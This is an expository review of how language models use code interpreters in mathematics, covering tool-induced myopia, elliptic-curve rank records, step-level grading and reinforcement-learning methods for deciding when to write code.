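### From a table of cases to a formula

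More than half of the answers in this study, 73 of 133, were symbolic expressions, and some of them gave a formula for infinitely many cases. One problem asks how many rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 2n meet three conditions. The values must alternately fall and rise, starting with a fall. Applying the rearrangement twice must restore the original order. And no four values, read from left to right, may increase. GPT-5.5 listed the rearrangements for small n and counted

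1, 2, 6, 14, 35, 89, …

It then wrote a faster program to extend the list and compared the counts with the Motzkin numbers, a well-known sequence that starts 1, 1, 2, 4, 9, 21, 51, 127. Writing Mₖ for the term with index k, starting from M₀ = 1, it found the formula

Mₙ₊₁ − 2Mₙ₋₁ + Mₙ₋₃.

For n = 6, this gives 127 − 2 · 21 + 4 = 89, as it should. The formula is the correct answer, but GPT-5.5 found it by matching numbers, and the match doesn't explain why these rearrangements are related to Motzkin numbers, which count certain paths on a grid.

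In Snopov and Magai's main case study, the task is to find formulas for two torsion orders of each knot in a family with parameters p and k. Torsion orders come from a theory called knot Floer homology, and SageMath has no command for either one. GPT-5.5 instead used SageMath to calculate each knot's Alexander polynomial from a description of the knot as a braid, then looked at the gaps between the exponents. With k = 1, the gaps for p = 4 were 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1. The largest gap was p − 1 for every p from 2 to 6, so the model conjectured that the first torsion order is p − 1.

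For the other torsion order, it used the gaps to build matrices and reduced them to a standard form. For p from 4 to 8, the results matched (p − 2)/2, rounded down. It repeated both calculations with k = 2 and k = 3 for p from 3 to 6 and got the same results, so it concluded that k doesn't matter. Larger cases ran out of time or crashed.

Both formulas are correct for every k and every p in the question's range. The model had tested only a few values, and Snopov and Magai describe its calculations as evidence from finitely many cases rather than a proof. The experiment also depended on theory, because the gaps between exponents give the torsion order only by a known result about this type of knot. The model had to recall that result before it could choose anything useful to calculate.

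A calculation can be a proof if it includes a guaranteed bound on its error. Another problem in the study is to find how long an object takes to travel from one massive body to another along a particular orbit. The source paper used interval arithmetic, which stores every number as a range certain to contain the true value, to prove that the time is between 2.42710599795 and 2.42710599796. GPT-5.5 used ordinary numerical integration and got 2.427105997955, which is inside the range. The results agreed across several settings, which made the estimate convincing but did not guarantee a bound on its error.

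Models solved some problems using theory alone. One problem was to find the dimension of a space built from polynomials of degree 26 in five variables. There are 27,405 possible products of the variables at that degree, so a direct calculation would be large. A model without tools noticed that 26 = 2⁵ − 1 − 5, recalled a theorem for degrees of this form and correctly answered 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Across the study, models solved four problems only when they had no tools. Every model failed on eleven others, with or without tools, which Snopov and Magai attribute to a need for deep theoretical insight.

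The study's choice of problems limits how far its results apply to the rest of mathematics. The researchers started with 633 problems and kept the 300 whose answers software could convert to a standard form. A language model then removed those that seemed unsuitable for SageMath, keeping only problems with objects that SageMath can represent, answers that experiments can explore and intermediate steps that SageMath can carry out. The researchers sampled 133 of the remaining 219. The average gain of 9.7 points therefore applies to research problems selected because computation looked useful. The selection excluded problems that call for a proof, or for a definition that makes a subject clearer.

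### Elliptic curves and the limits of a search

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows what computation can settle in research mathematics and what it leaves open. Mathematicians want to find the rational points on such a curve, which are the points whose coordinates are both whole numbers or fractions. The curve y² = x³ − 2, for example, passes through (3, 5), because 27 − 2 = 25. The tangent line at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), another rational point. Drawing more lines through known points and reflecting the results across the horizontal axis produces infinitely many others. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all its rational points this way, not counting points that lead to only finitely many others. The rank of y² = x³ − 2 is 1.

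Whether the ranks of elliptic curves can grow without limit is a major open question (Bischoff, *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*). The record stood at 28 from 2006 until 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. According to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024), they searched a family of curves for which theory already supplied 17 independent points. They looked for more points on the most promising curves and found 12 on one of them. Theory greatly reduced the number of points the search had to find.

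Three more records followed in 2026. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* credits Anthropic's Claude, working with Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, with a curve of rank at least 30, posted on 20 August, and one of rank at least 31, posted three days later. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li then found a curve of rank at least 32, which the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on 17 October.

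Two checks are enough to prove these claims, and anyone with suitable software can run them without knowing how the search worked. The page *Rank ≥ 32*, on the mathematician Andrej Dujella's website, gives the record curve, whose two main coefficients have 71 and 106 digits, and lists 32 points on it. A program first substitutes each point into the equation to confirm that it lies on the curve. It then calculates a number called the regulator, which is nonzero exactly when the points are independent. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* gives a regulator of about 5.5 × 10³⁹ for the curve of rank at least 31.

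The checks give only a lower bound on each rank, because there may be more independent points that haven't been found. The conclusion that the ranks are exactly 30, 31 and 32 depends on both the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the generalized Riemann hypothesis being true.

Epoch AI listed finding a curve of rank 30 as a challenge for AI in the hope that a solution would come from a useful new idea. Bischoff says that Alpöge and Howell, who both know the field well, gave Claude a relatively simple prompt. The curve and its points prove the record, but they don't show whether the search used a new idea.

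We still don't know whether ranks have a limit, just as we didn't when the record was 28. Each new record shows only that ranks can exceed one more number, whereas a proof that they have no limit must show this for every number, and a proof that they have one must cover infinitely many curves at once.

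## When output takes the place of an argument

When language models with an interpreter write up a solution, they sometimes check a range of cases, get the expected result, and state the general claim as if it followed. This is like presenting an elliptic curve of record rank as proof that ranks have no limit, which no number theorist would do.

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this "tool-induced myopia", meaning that access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. The term applies only when the model calls the interpreter correctly and the code runs without errors, so the fault lies in how the model uses the output. The model might list cases instead of proving a claim, skip a derivation, or stop as soon as the code returns something plausible. Having Python evaluate a determinant doesn't count if the model also gives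 the derivation around it. The paper classes the failure as a type of hallucination, although every sentence in such a solution may be true.

### Three correct answers without a full argument

One of their examples asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first considered only the case where the two largest numbers form the third pair. This gave one set, 6 to 11, since 6 · 9 + 7 · 8 = 10 · 11. The model then wrote a script that tried every pairing up to some bound and found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. It answered with all three because the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

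The answer is correct, and without the script the model would have missed two of the sets. But the search doesn't rule out a fourth set beyond the bound. A little algebra does. If n is the smallest number, the single product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The sum of the other two products is at least 2n² + 6n, because the four numbers in it exceed n by at least 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 in total. From n = 7 up, the sum is always larger than the single product, which leaves six cases:

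```python
from itertools import permutations

for n in range(1, 7):
    if any(a*b + c*d == e*f
           for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(range(n, n + 6))):
        print(n)
```

The program prints 1, 2 and 6. This short search is a proof only when combined with the inequality, without which even a search up to a million would not be one.

Another problem concerns a "lame king", which moves like a chess king but cannot move vertically. It starts in the corner of a 7 × 7 board and can't revisit a cell. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered that the king can visit at most 43 cells. To show that 44 is impossible, the model referred to a "cut-counting" argument that it never gave, and it suggested a computer search for a path of 43 cells.

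Both parts have short proofs. Every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 cells, so the path can include at most 22 cells from the odd columns, for a total of 43. To visit that many, the king can zigzag down columns 1 and 2, up columns 3 and 4 and down columns 5 and 6, then step into column 7. The model had written that every move changes the column by one, but it didn't use this to finish the proof.

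In the last example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 needed a formula for the number of subsets of n points that can lie on polynomials of unusually low degree. It used code to explore small cases and found that 2^(n−1) − n matched for n = 2, 3 and 4, where the values are 0, 1 and 4. The formula (n − 2)² gives the same three values, and the two formulas first differ at n = 5, where the first gives 11 and the second gives 9. Claude also spent much of this solution fixing its own code, so the example does not clearly meet the condition that the code runs without errors.

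### Why final-answer grading can't detect it

Grading only the final answer gives all three solutions full marks, because a model that proves the lame king's limit and one that finds it by search both answer 43.

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how many faulty arguments can be missed by grading only the final answer. They turned inequality proofs into questions with answers that a computer can check. For example, a model might be asked to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. With a = b = 1, the two sides are equal at C = 2, and trying a few other values suggests that 2 is the answer. The proof is that (√a − √b)² can't be negative. A solution that only tries values gets the same mark as one that gives this proof.

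Sheng and colleagues therefore added four model judges to check the steps of each solution. One looked for general conclusions drawn from a few examples, which they call "toy cases", and the others looked for logical gaps, unjustified approximations and miscalculations. They tested 29 models on 200 new olympiad-level problems. When a solution also had to pass these checks, accuracy fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%.

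Models generalize from small cases even without an interpreter. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports how human experts graded eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where every problem requires a proof. The models worked without outside computation, yet they often asserted that a pattern from small numbers held in general. Petrov and colleagues note that generalizing this way can work well when only a numerical answer is needed. They also blame training that rewards final answers for behavior like that of Alibaba's QwQ, which correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfy one problem's condition but gave only the number 2 as its boxed answer.

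So the interpreter can't be the only cause of the failure. But it makes small cases much easier to collect, which could make a model more likely to rely on them. To find out, researchers have to compare solutions from the same model with and without code.

### The problems and the measures

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues made this comparison on a set of contest problems they call PYMATH. They kept the 1,679 candidate problems for which GPT-5 judged that Python would help but would not be enough on its own. Most of these, 1,448, came from Omni-MATH, which Lin and Xu also used. They set aside 1,000 problems for testing and used the rest for training.

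To check the selection, two of the researchers labelled 40 random candidates themselves. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% (apparently 16 out of 21) of the problems it had labelled "helpful but not sufficient". PYMATH may therefore include a fair number of problems that a program can solve outright, and leaving the work to the program is not a failure on those problems.

Seven models attempted the test problems with and without their developers' own interpreters, and decided for themselves when to run code. The researchers used four measures:

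- Accuracy is the share of correct final answers.
- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks. GPT-5 splits the reference into small steps and lists the missing ones.
- The win rate comes from showing GPT-5 two solutions by the same model, one written with code and one without, in random order. GPT-5 rates each from 0 to 5 for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and calculation, categories adapted from Petrov and colleagues. The solution with the lower average wins.
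- The step score comes from a small Qwen model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps, which judges whether the steps in a solution are correct.

The researchers calculated the last three measures only on problems the model answered correctly, because they wanted to know how a model reasons when it succeeds.

### More correct answers, fewer steps

In the table, each arrow runs from the result in words alone to the result with an interpreter. All figures are percentages.

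| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Step score | Win rate with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 47.3 |
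| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 | 47.6 |

With code, average accuracy rose by 5.5 points, but solutions from all seven models left out more of the reference steps (a higher miss rate), and the step score fell for six. GPT-5 best fits the description of tool-induced myopia, since it solved more problems with code but did clearly worse on all three measures of reasoning.

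GPT-5 found fewer algebra and arithmetic mistakes in the models' solutions when the models had access to code. But errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common for nearly every model, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

Most of the average gain in accuracy came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the only two models whose solutions with code won the pairwise comparison, although o4-mini's win was narrow enough to amount to a tie. The other five gained only 1.3 points on average and lost the comparison. So GPT-5 judged the reasoning to be worse with code only for the models that gained less from the interpreter.

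Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that models without tools won "up to 41.5% more often". This figure comes from the ratio of GPT-4.1 mini's win rates, which were 58.6% for solutions in words and 41.4% for solutions with code. Claude Opus 4 had almost exactly the reverse result, with its solutions with code winning about 42% more often by the same calculation.

The measures also contradict each other. Claude's step score fell by 20 points, more than half of the total drop across the seven models, even though GPT-5 preferred Claude's solutions with code. The step score also ranks GPT-5 last and GPT-4.1 mini first, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are unreliable for long, complex reasoning, and use them mainly to compare two versions of the same model. Even in that comparison, code may change the style of a solution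 enough to affect the score.

### How much the measures can show

A miss rate of 46% for solutions in words means that models reached correct answers while omitting almost half of the reference steps. Some of those omissions must be gaps, but others reflect a different route, because a valid proof can share few steps with the reference. The researchers acknowledge that the measure may penalize such proofs. The increase in the miss rate with code is also small, about a quarter of a step for a ten-step reference solution.

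The two versions may not have been scored on the same problems. If the researchers calculated the miss rate and step score only over the problems each version solved, o4-mini's figures cover 451 problems in words and 644 with code. The additional problems are probably harder, and a model is likely to leave more gaps on hard problems. The pairwise comparison avoids this because both solutions address the same problem, but it may cover few problems. If both solutions had to be correct, GPT-4.1's comparison covers at most the 246 problems it solved in words, and its 54 to 46 split could easily be due to chance.

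GPT-5 also selected the problems, listed the missing steps, chose the winners and classified the errors. Petrov and colleagues tested three models as graders of olympiad proofs, and two of them consistently inflated scores, by a factor of up to 22. The third, o4-mini, was closer to the human graders but gave 41.3% more points to solutions from OpenAI's models. That kind of bias matters less when both solutions come from the same model, but a judge might still prefer a solution that looks like a traditional derivation, whether or not its steps are sound.

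Newer models are still unreliable judges of difficult proofs. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna grade 137 written proofs of research-level results in number theory as correct, partial or seriously flawed. The models agreed with the human verdict 66.2% of the time, were too lenient in 20.0% of cases and were too strict in 13.9%. Contest solutions are easier to judge, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave GPT-5 a reference solution when it looked for missing steps. But average differences of a few points are small compared with errors of this size.

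### More calls, or harder problems

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped the correct solutions by how many times the model had run code: up to 3 times, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. For most models, solutions with more calls had more missing steps and lower step scores, and lost more often to the solution in words. The trend sometimes reversed in the last group, which contained few solutions. The length and complexity of the code did not correlate significantly with the miss rate.

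The researchers take the trend as evidence that relying more on the tool makes the reasoning worse, but they didn't assign the number of calls. A model runs code more often when a problem is hard or its first ideas fail, and in those cases it is also most likely to lack a proof. The pairwise comparison partly controls for difficulty, since both solutions are to the same problem. But it can't show whether a model stopped looking for an argument because it had code or kept running code because it couldn't find an argument.

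Claude Opus 4 is hard to fit into the explanation. It used code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, yet its solutions with code won most of their comparisons. Limiting the same model to zero, two or ten code calls on the same problems would better test whether the calls make solutions worse.

### Thirty-eight of seventy solutions

The researchers also read 70 solutions themselves and found tool-induced myopia in 38 of them (54.3%). That is a poor estimate of how common the failure is, because they read only solutions they already suspected. Each had a correct answer, had been judged worse than the solution in words, and had at least one step that the step-scoring model marked as wrong. Among the solutions that met these criteria, they chose the ten with the highest miss rates for each model.

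So in nearly half of the most suspicious cases, two of the researchers who had defined the failure didn't find it. They also didn't examine a comparable group of solutions written without code, some of which presumably also generalized from a few cases. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues left the figure out of the abstract when they published the work at the ACL conference in July 2026.

The audit is more useful as a description of the failure. Phrases such as "let's verify numerically" or "use code to check possible values" often came just before the point where an argument was missing. GPT-5 usually used no such phrase and gave the program's result in place of a derivation, so a search for these phrases would usually miss its failures.

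### Related evidence from 2026

Several later results are consistent with this, although none repeats the comparison. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that models with code execution resorted to brute-force computation and generally did worse than models without code execution, so its main runs had code switched off. Timeouts and errors caused the harm there, whereas tool-induced myopia concerns code that runs properly. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) reports that tool calls on mathematical tasks can shorten a model's reasoning without necessarily improving its answer.

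The Ramanujan Challenge is a test closer to real mathematical work. Its problems give formulas for constants such as π, which a computer can check numerically to many digits but which may be hard to prove. Participants, most or all of whom used AI, submitted written proofs, usually with supporting code. Sorani and colleagues classified each submission by the weakest kind of evidence it relied on. The written proof was correct in only 6% of submissions that relied on a numerical check, compared with 52% of those whose weakest evidence was a symbolic calculation, which manipulates exact formulas.

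This fits the idea that numerical agreement can take the place of an argument, but the participants chose their own tools, and someone who can't find a derivation may have only a numerical check to offer. The 17 submissions without code had the highest rate of correct proofs, but two people sent in 15 of them, so their skill probably explains the result better than the absence of code. The gap between numerical and symbolic checks is more informative, since both involve running programs. Code that carries out the steps of a proof is much closer to an argument than code that checks numerically that both sides of a formula match.

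Some models use the interpreter as the researchers would like, to confirm reasoning they have already done rather than to find the solution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking doing this, and Snopov and Magai inferred much the same about the strongest models in their study of research problems. All seven models in the PYMATH comparison are more than a year old, so newer ones may substitute output for argument less often, though only a new comparison would show whether they do.

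### Two attempts at a remedy

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues first tried to correct the behaviour in GPT-4.1 by adding a one-sentence instruction to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution through mathematical reasoning.

They also trained the model with direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. To make the rejected ones, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite passages that followed a block of code, so that they leaned on the output and left out steps. Both solutions in a pair reached the same correct answer, so the training couldn't reward accuracy. The results, in percent, were:

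| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Miss rate | Step score | Wins against ordinary use of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 24.6 | 48.1 | 88.6 | 54.4 |
| With code | 27.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | – |
| With code and the added sentence | 25.1 | 49.4 | 82.9 | 52.7 |
| With code after preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 83.3 | 58.2 |

Adding the sentence erased most of the interpreter's gain, lowering accuracy by 1.9 points while improving the miss rate by only half a point. The win rates of 45.6% and 52.7% come from different comparisons, although the researchers describe them as a rise. The first is for ordinary use of code against words alone, and the second is for the added sentence against ordinary use of code. With at most about 250 problems, 52.7% is also close enough to an even split to be chance.

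Preference training worked better. The trained model left out fewer reference steps than GPT-4.1 did when working in words, and it beat the ordinary version with code in 58.2% of comparisons. It kept the gain in accuracy and added 0.6 points, which is only six problems. GPT-5 again judged the solutions, and nobody compared the trained model directly with GPT-4.1 working in words.

Both remedies lowered the step score below its level with ordinary use of code. Either the longer derivations contained more wrong steps, or the score doesn't measure what the researchers wanted to improve. Human graders could settle this by reading the proofs. They could also check whether the trained model supplies the missing arguments or has mainly learned to avoid the phrases that the researchers had suggested for the rejected solutions, such as "a straightforward numerical check shows".

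The training used only solutions that GPT-4.1 had written itself, which suggests that the model could already write fuller derivations but often didn't when it had code. This is a weaker claim than saying the model had lost reasoning ability, and it applies only to problems the model could solve. Instructing a model to rely less on the program's output won't enable it to prove something it otherwise couldn't.

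## Choosing when to write code and when to believe it

A model with an interpreter has to decide whether to write a program and how much to believe the output. Few questions come with instructions on either point. Researchers have found that models often do both badly, and have tried to improve these decisions with prompts, training and outside rules.

### Code is not always the better choice

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, tested six models on 14 tasks, including multiplication, logic puzzles and planning for robots. A correct program could solve every one of them. The models are obsolete now, but the study shows clearly how a free choice can go wrong. These are GPT-4o's success rates on six of the tasks, in percent:

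| Task | Words only | Code only | GPT-4o's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying whole numbers | 38 | 100 | 84 |
| Game of 24 | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| Planning a path | 44 | 71 | 54 |
| Assigning robots to lift boxes | 57 | 30 | 50 |
| Working out dates | 88 | 64 | 76 |
| GSM-Hard | 80 | 82 | 79 |

In all six rows, GPT-4o would have done better by using the better of the two fixed methods for the whole task. On three of the other eight tasks, its own choice beat both fixed methods.

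The 5% score for code on the game of 24 looks odd, because a short search solves the game. The player combines four given numbers to make 24. Given 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-4o mini tried (6 · 4) · (12 − 1) = 264, then (12 − 6) · 4 + 1 = 25, then 6 · 4 − (12 − 1) = 13, and used Python only to evaluate these guesses. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried different orders and operations, and such a search soon finds (6 − 4) · 12 · 1. When Chen and colleagues told models to answer in code, the models often wrote programs that only evaluated guesses. A different instruction, borrowed from the agent framework AutoGen, raised GPT-4o's score on the game to 88%.

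The researchers give two other reasons why code can do worse. First, some programs are hard to write. One for the box-lifting task never finished running, while an answer in words was at least partly right. Second, they think the code format restricts a model's reasoning on tasks such as working out dates.

Larger models were sometimes worse than smaller ones at choosing when to use code. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code, and got both right. It made its mistakes on numbers in between, which it still multiplied without code. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at smaller numbers and got every product right. In the game of 24, GPT-4o never used code when it had the choice, and both smaller models did better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The evidence comes from two tasks and one company's models, so it doesn't establish a general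 rule about size.

Asking a model to rate its own chances with each method helped GPT-4o, but over all six models it did worse on average than always using code. The best approach on average was to have the model answer once in words and once in code and then combine the answers, though this took more tokens and time.

### Learning the choice from results

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to write code without anyone labelling which questions need it. In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, with no extra reward for using code, even if the code ran.

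The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked solutions in which code replaced the hand calculations. This model scored 40.9% on AIME 2024. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 67.0%, while a text-only version scored 40.0% after 1,080 steps. The average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, and the first program appeared earlier in the response. The model also learned to repair its code. In one case, a program failed because it called an undefined function, and the model identified the error and rewrote the program.

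By the end of training, nearly 98% of responses contained code, so the model seems to write code by default rather than decide case by case. This does little harm on the AIME, where almost every answer comes from a calculation. But Feng and colleagues tested the model only on AIME problems, so their results can't show whether it would avoid writing code when a question needs no computation.

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a wider mix of 144 reasoning and planning tasks, training models on 107 and testing them on the other 37. Ordinary reinforcement learning added up to 27.4 points when they trained on a single task, but only about 3 points when they trained on all 107.

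The reason is the training method, GRPO, which has the model attempt a problem several times and gives each attempt an "advantage" that measures how its reward compares with the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, they provide no training signal. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the strength of the signal depends on p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½ and zero at p = 0 or 1. Many of the 107 tasks were so hard that the model almost never succeeded, so they provided little signal.

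The researchers therefore estimated p for each problem from 20 attempts, written in words, code or both, and trained first on problems with p near ½. This raised the average gain from reinforcement learning to 9.3 points. Their 14-billion-parameter model went from 44.1% to 72.4% on the test tasks, slightly above GPT-4o with its own interpreter (70.9%). Most of the improvement came from an earlier stage, in which the models imitated successful solutions by GPT-4o. Models that learned from the same number of solutions in words only, or in code only, improved less than the model that learned from a mix, which also began to write programs that checked its earlier answers. A simple rule could mark every task, so none required a proof.

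### Why a bonus for early code failed

Models with an interpreter tend to reason in words first and call it late, for a last calculation or a check. Lin and Xu, in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, wanted their model to experiment earlier. They first added a small bonus to the reward for a correct answer if its first program came sooner than the group's average, and a small penalty if it came later:

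R = 1 + δ · (t − average t) / (standard deviation of t).

Here t is the position of the first program in the response, and δ is negative. The reward also capped the bonus, but the example below leaves out the cap. Training with this reward soon became unstable and collapsed.

GRPO calculates the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a problem are all correct, and their first programs start after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. With δ = −0.1, the rewards are about 1.13, 1.04, 0.96 and 0.87. Subtracting the average removes the 1 that each attempt earned for being correct. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences that remain, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Shrinking δ doesn't reduce these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion.

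Training would thus make two of the correct solutions less likely. It would penalize the last one more than it penalizes a wrong answer in a group that is half right and half wrong, where the plain advantages are +1 and −1.

Lin and Xu solved this with a method they call advantage shaping. They calculate the advantage A from correctness alone, and only then adjust it for timing:

A′ = A + δ · (t − average t) / (average response length).

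The adjustment can't exceed a fixed fraction of A, such as 70%, so a correct answer never has a negative advantage. If the same four attempts are in a group with four wrong ones, A = 1 for the correct answers. With δ = −2 and an average length of 8,000 tokens, the earliest then has an advantage of 1.375 and the latest 0.625. If the whole group is correct, A is zero and so is the adjustment.

With the new method, the first program appeared about 1,000 tokens into the response instead of about 4,000, and the number of programs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the last problem of AIME 2025, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Accuracy on AIME 2025 didn't change. Lin and Xu present this as a success because they changed the model's style without harming its results, but it also means that calling code earlier and more often brought no measurable benefit.

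Here, unlike in the PYMATH study, training raised the number of calls, so harder problems can't explain the increase. The extra calls didn't lower accuracy, but nobody graded the solutions for tool-induced myopia.

### Reasoning mainly in code

Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, find three faults in reasoning that alternates between words and code. Often the model finishes its derivation in words and runs a program only to confirm it. Sometimes it miscalculates a value in words and copies it into the program as a constant, where the interpreter can't detect the mistake. It also tends to describe an algorithm step by step in words and then repeat it in Python.

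Their alternative, THINC, allows one short plan in words. After that the model writes only programs, each of which can build on the output of the earlier ones, until it gives the answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,200 such solutions from a larger model, followed by reinforcement learning. These are average scores over five sets of contest problems, three of them from the AIME:

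| Model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, words only | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with Python but no further training | 62.6 |
| ASTER-4B, alternating words and code | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, words only | 75.2 |
| THINC-4B | 78.1 |

ASTER and THINC start from the same Qwen3 model, so comparing them is the fairest test of the two formats. THINC leads by about 4 points and makes 6.1 calls per problem instead of 11.1. But each average has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, and another team trained ASTER on its own data, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The format also wasn't enough by itself. After imitating the 12,200 solutions, the model scored only 48.1%, well below its starting score, and reinforcement learning added the other 30 points.

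Hwang and colleagues report that 99.2% of THINC's final answers appear in the output of one of its programs, compared with 88.4% for ReTool. This shows that the model followed the format, but not that a program worked out the answer. The same measure would count the program that printed "C" for the question about the wealthy CEO.

None of the five contest sets requires a proof, and the training solutions came only from problems with positive whole-number answers. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, comes closest to testing conceptual questions. THINC scored 66.5% on it and the original model 66.3%. THINC got more of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts, 91.4% compared with 83.8%, but random guessing among four options would reach about 99% on this measure.

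One of THINC's solutions shows that the format can leave out a proof. The problem is to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive integers a and b. In its plan, the model notes that a + b + ab = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. It then writes five programs, which count 70 such numbers, recount them in other ways and list some of the 30 that are missing. The plan already contained most of a proof, which the model did not need to complete to get full marks. A number n qualifies if n + 1 is a product of two different integers greater than 1, which is true unless n + 1 is a prime or the square of a prime. Between 2 and 101 there are 26 primes and 4 squares of primes, so 70 numbers remain.

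A worked example in the prompt for the larger model has a more serious gap. Someone colours a 100 × 100 grid, using no colour on more than 104 cells. The task is to find the smallest k for which some strip of k cells, in a row or column, must contain at least three colours. The programs rule out k = 11 with a pattern of 10 × 10 blocks. For k = 12 they cover only patterns made of rectangular blocks, although the claim is about every colouring. The answer, 12, is correct, but the example is presented as a model solution without the harder half of the argument.

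### Correct output that the model ignores

A program's output may disagree with the model's own reasoning. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read more than 32,000 solutions by open models that had learned to use Python through reinforcement learning. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained such a conflict, and in more than half of the conflicts the model being studied followed its own reasoning instead of the output.

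In one example, the task is to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. If u = x², the squared distance is u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81, which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The program returned 17, but the model answered 18, the value it had reached by reasoning in words.

The researchers call this "Tool Ignored", and count it as at least 15% of the errors for every model and test they examined. The figure may be somewhat too high, because they told the judging model to check whether the program's result was correct, but not whether the solver rejected it. A solution that just stated the right result badly could therefore count too. The study also concentrates on wrong answers, which makes a model's tendency to stick to its own reasoning look worse than it is, because when a model rightly rejects a faulty program's result, its solution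 is usually correct.

Xu and colleagues tried to correct the behaviour without retraining. They measured how confidently the model wrote its code by taking the geometric mean of the probability of the most likely token at each position, which a few uncertain tokens can pull down. If the result was at least 0.96, they inserted an instruction to believe the output. Otherwise they inserted an instruction to reconsider the code or the reasoning. Average accuracy on five sets of problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. Accuracy dropped when the threshold was set so low that the instruction was always to believe the output, and also when it was set very high.

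### Correct answers that the model gives up

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe what looks like the opposite failure. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* argues that tools can overturn answers a model already had right. The first version, from August 2025, was titled *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* and reported that tools consistently helped across nine kinds of reasoning. The results below come from the 2026 revision, which has the new title and new experiments.

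Researchers had three open models answer multiple-choice questions using Python and a Wikipedia search tool, and recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct option before and after each tool call. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, that probability rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points overall. But when the probability was already 80% or more before the call, it fell by an average of 15.5 points, and 15.9% of these calls turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

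One question asks for C(85, 82), the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. This equals both 98,770 and C(85, 3), and the correct option combines the two. The model gave that option a probability of 99%. Python confirmed that C(85, 82) and C(85, 3) both equal 98,770. The model then switched to the option with only the number, on the grounds that it was more direct.

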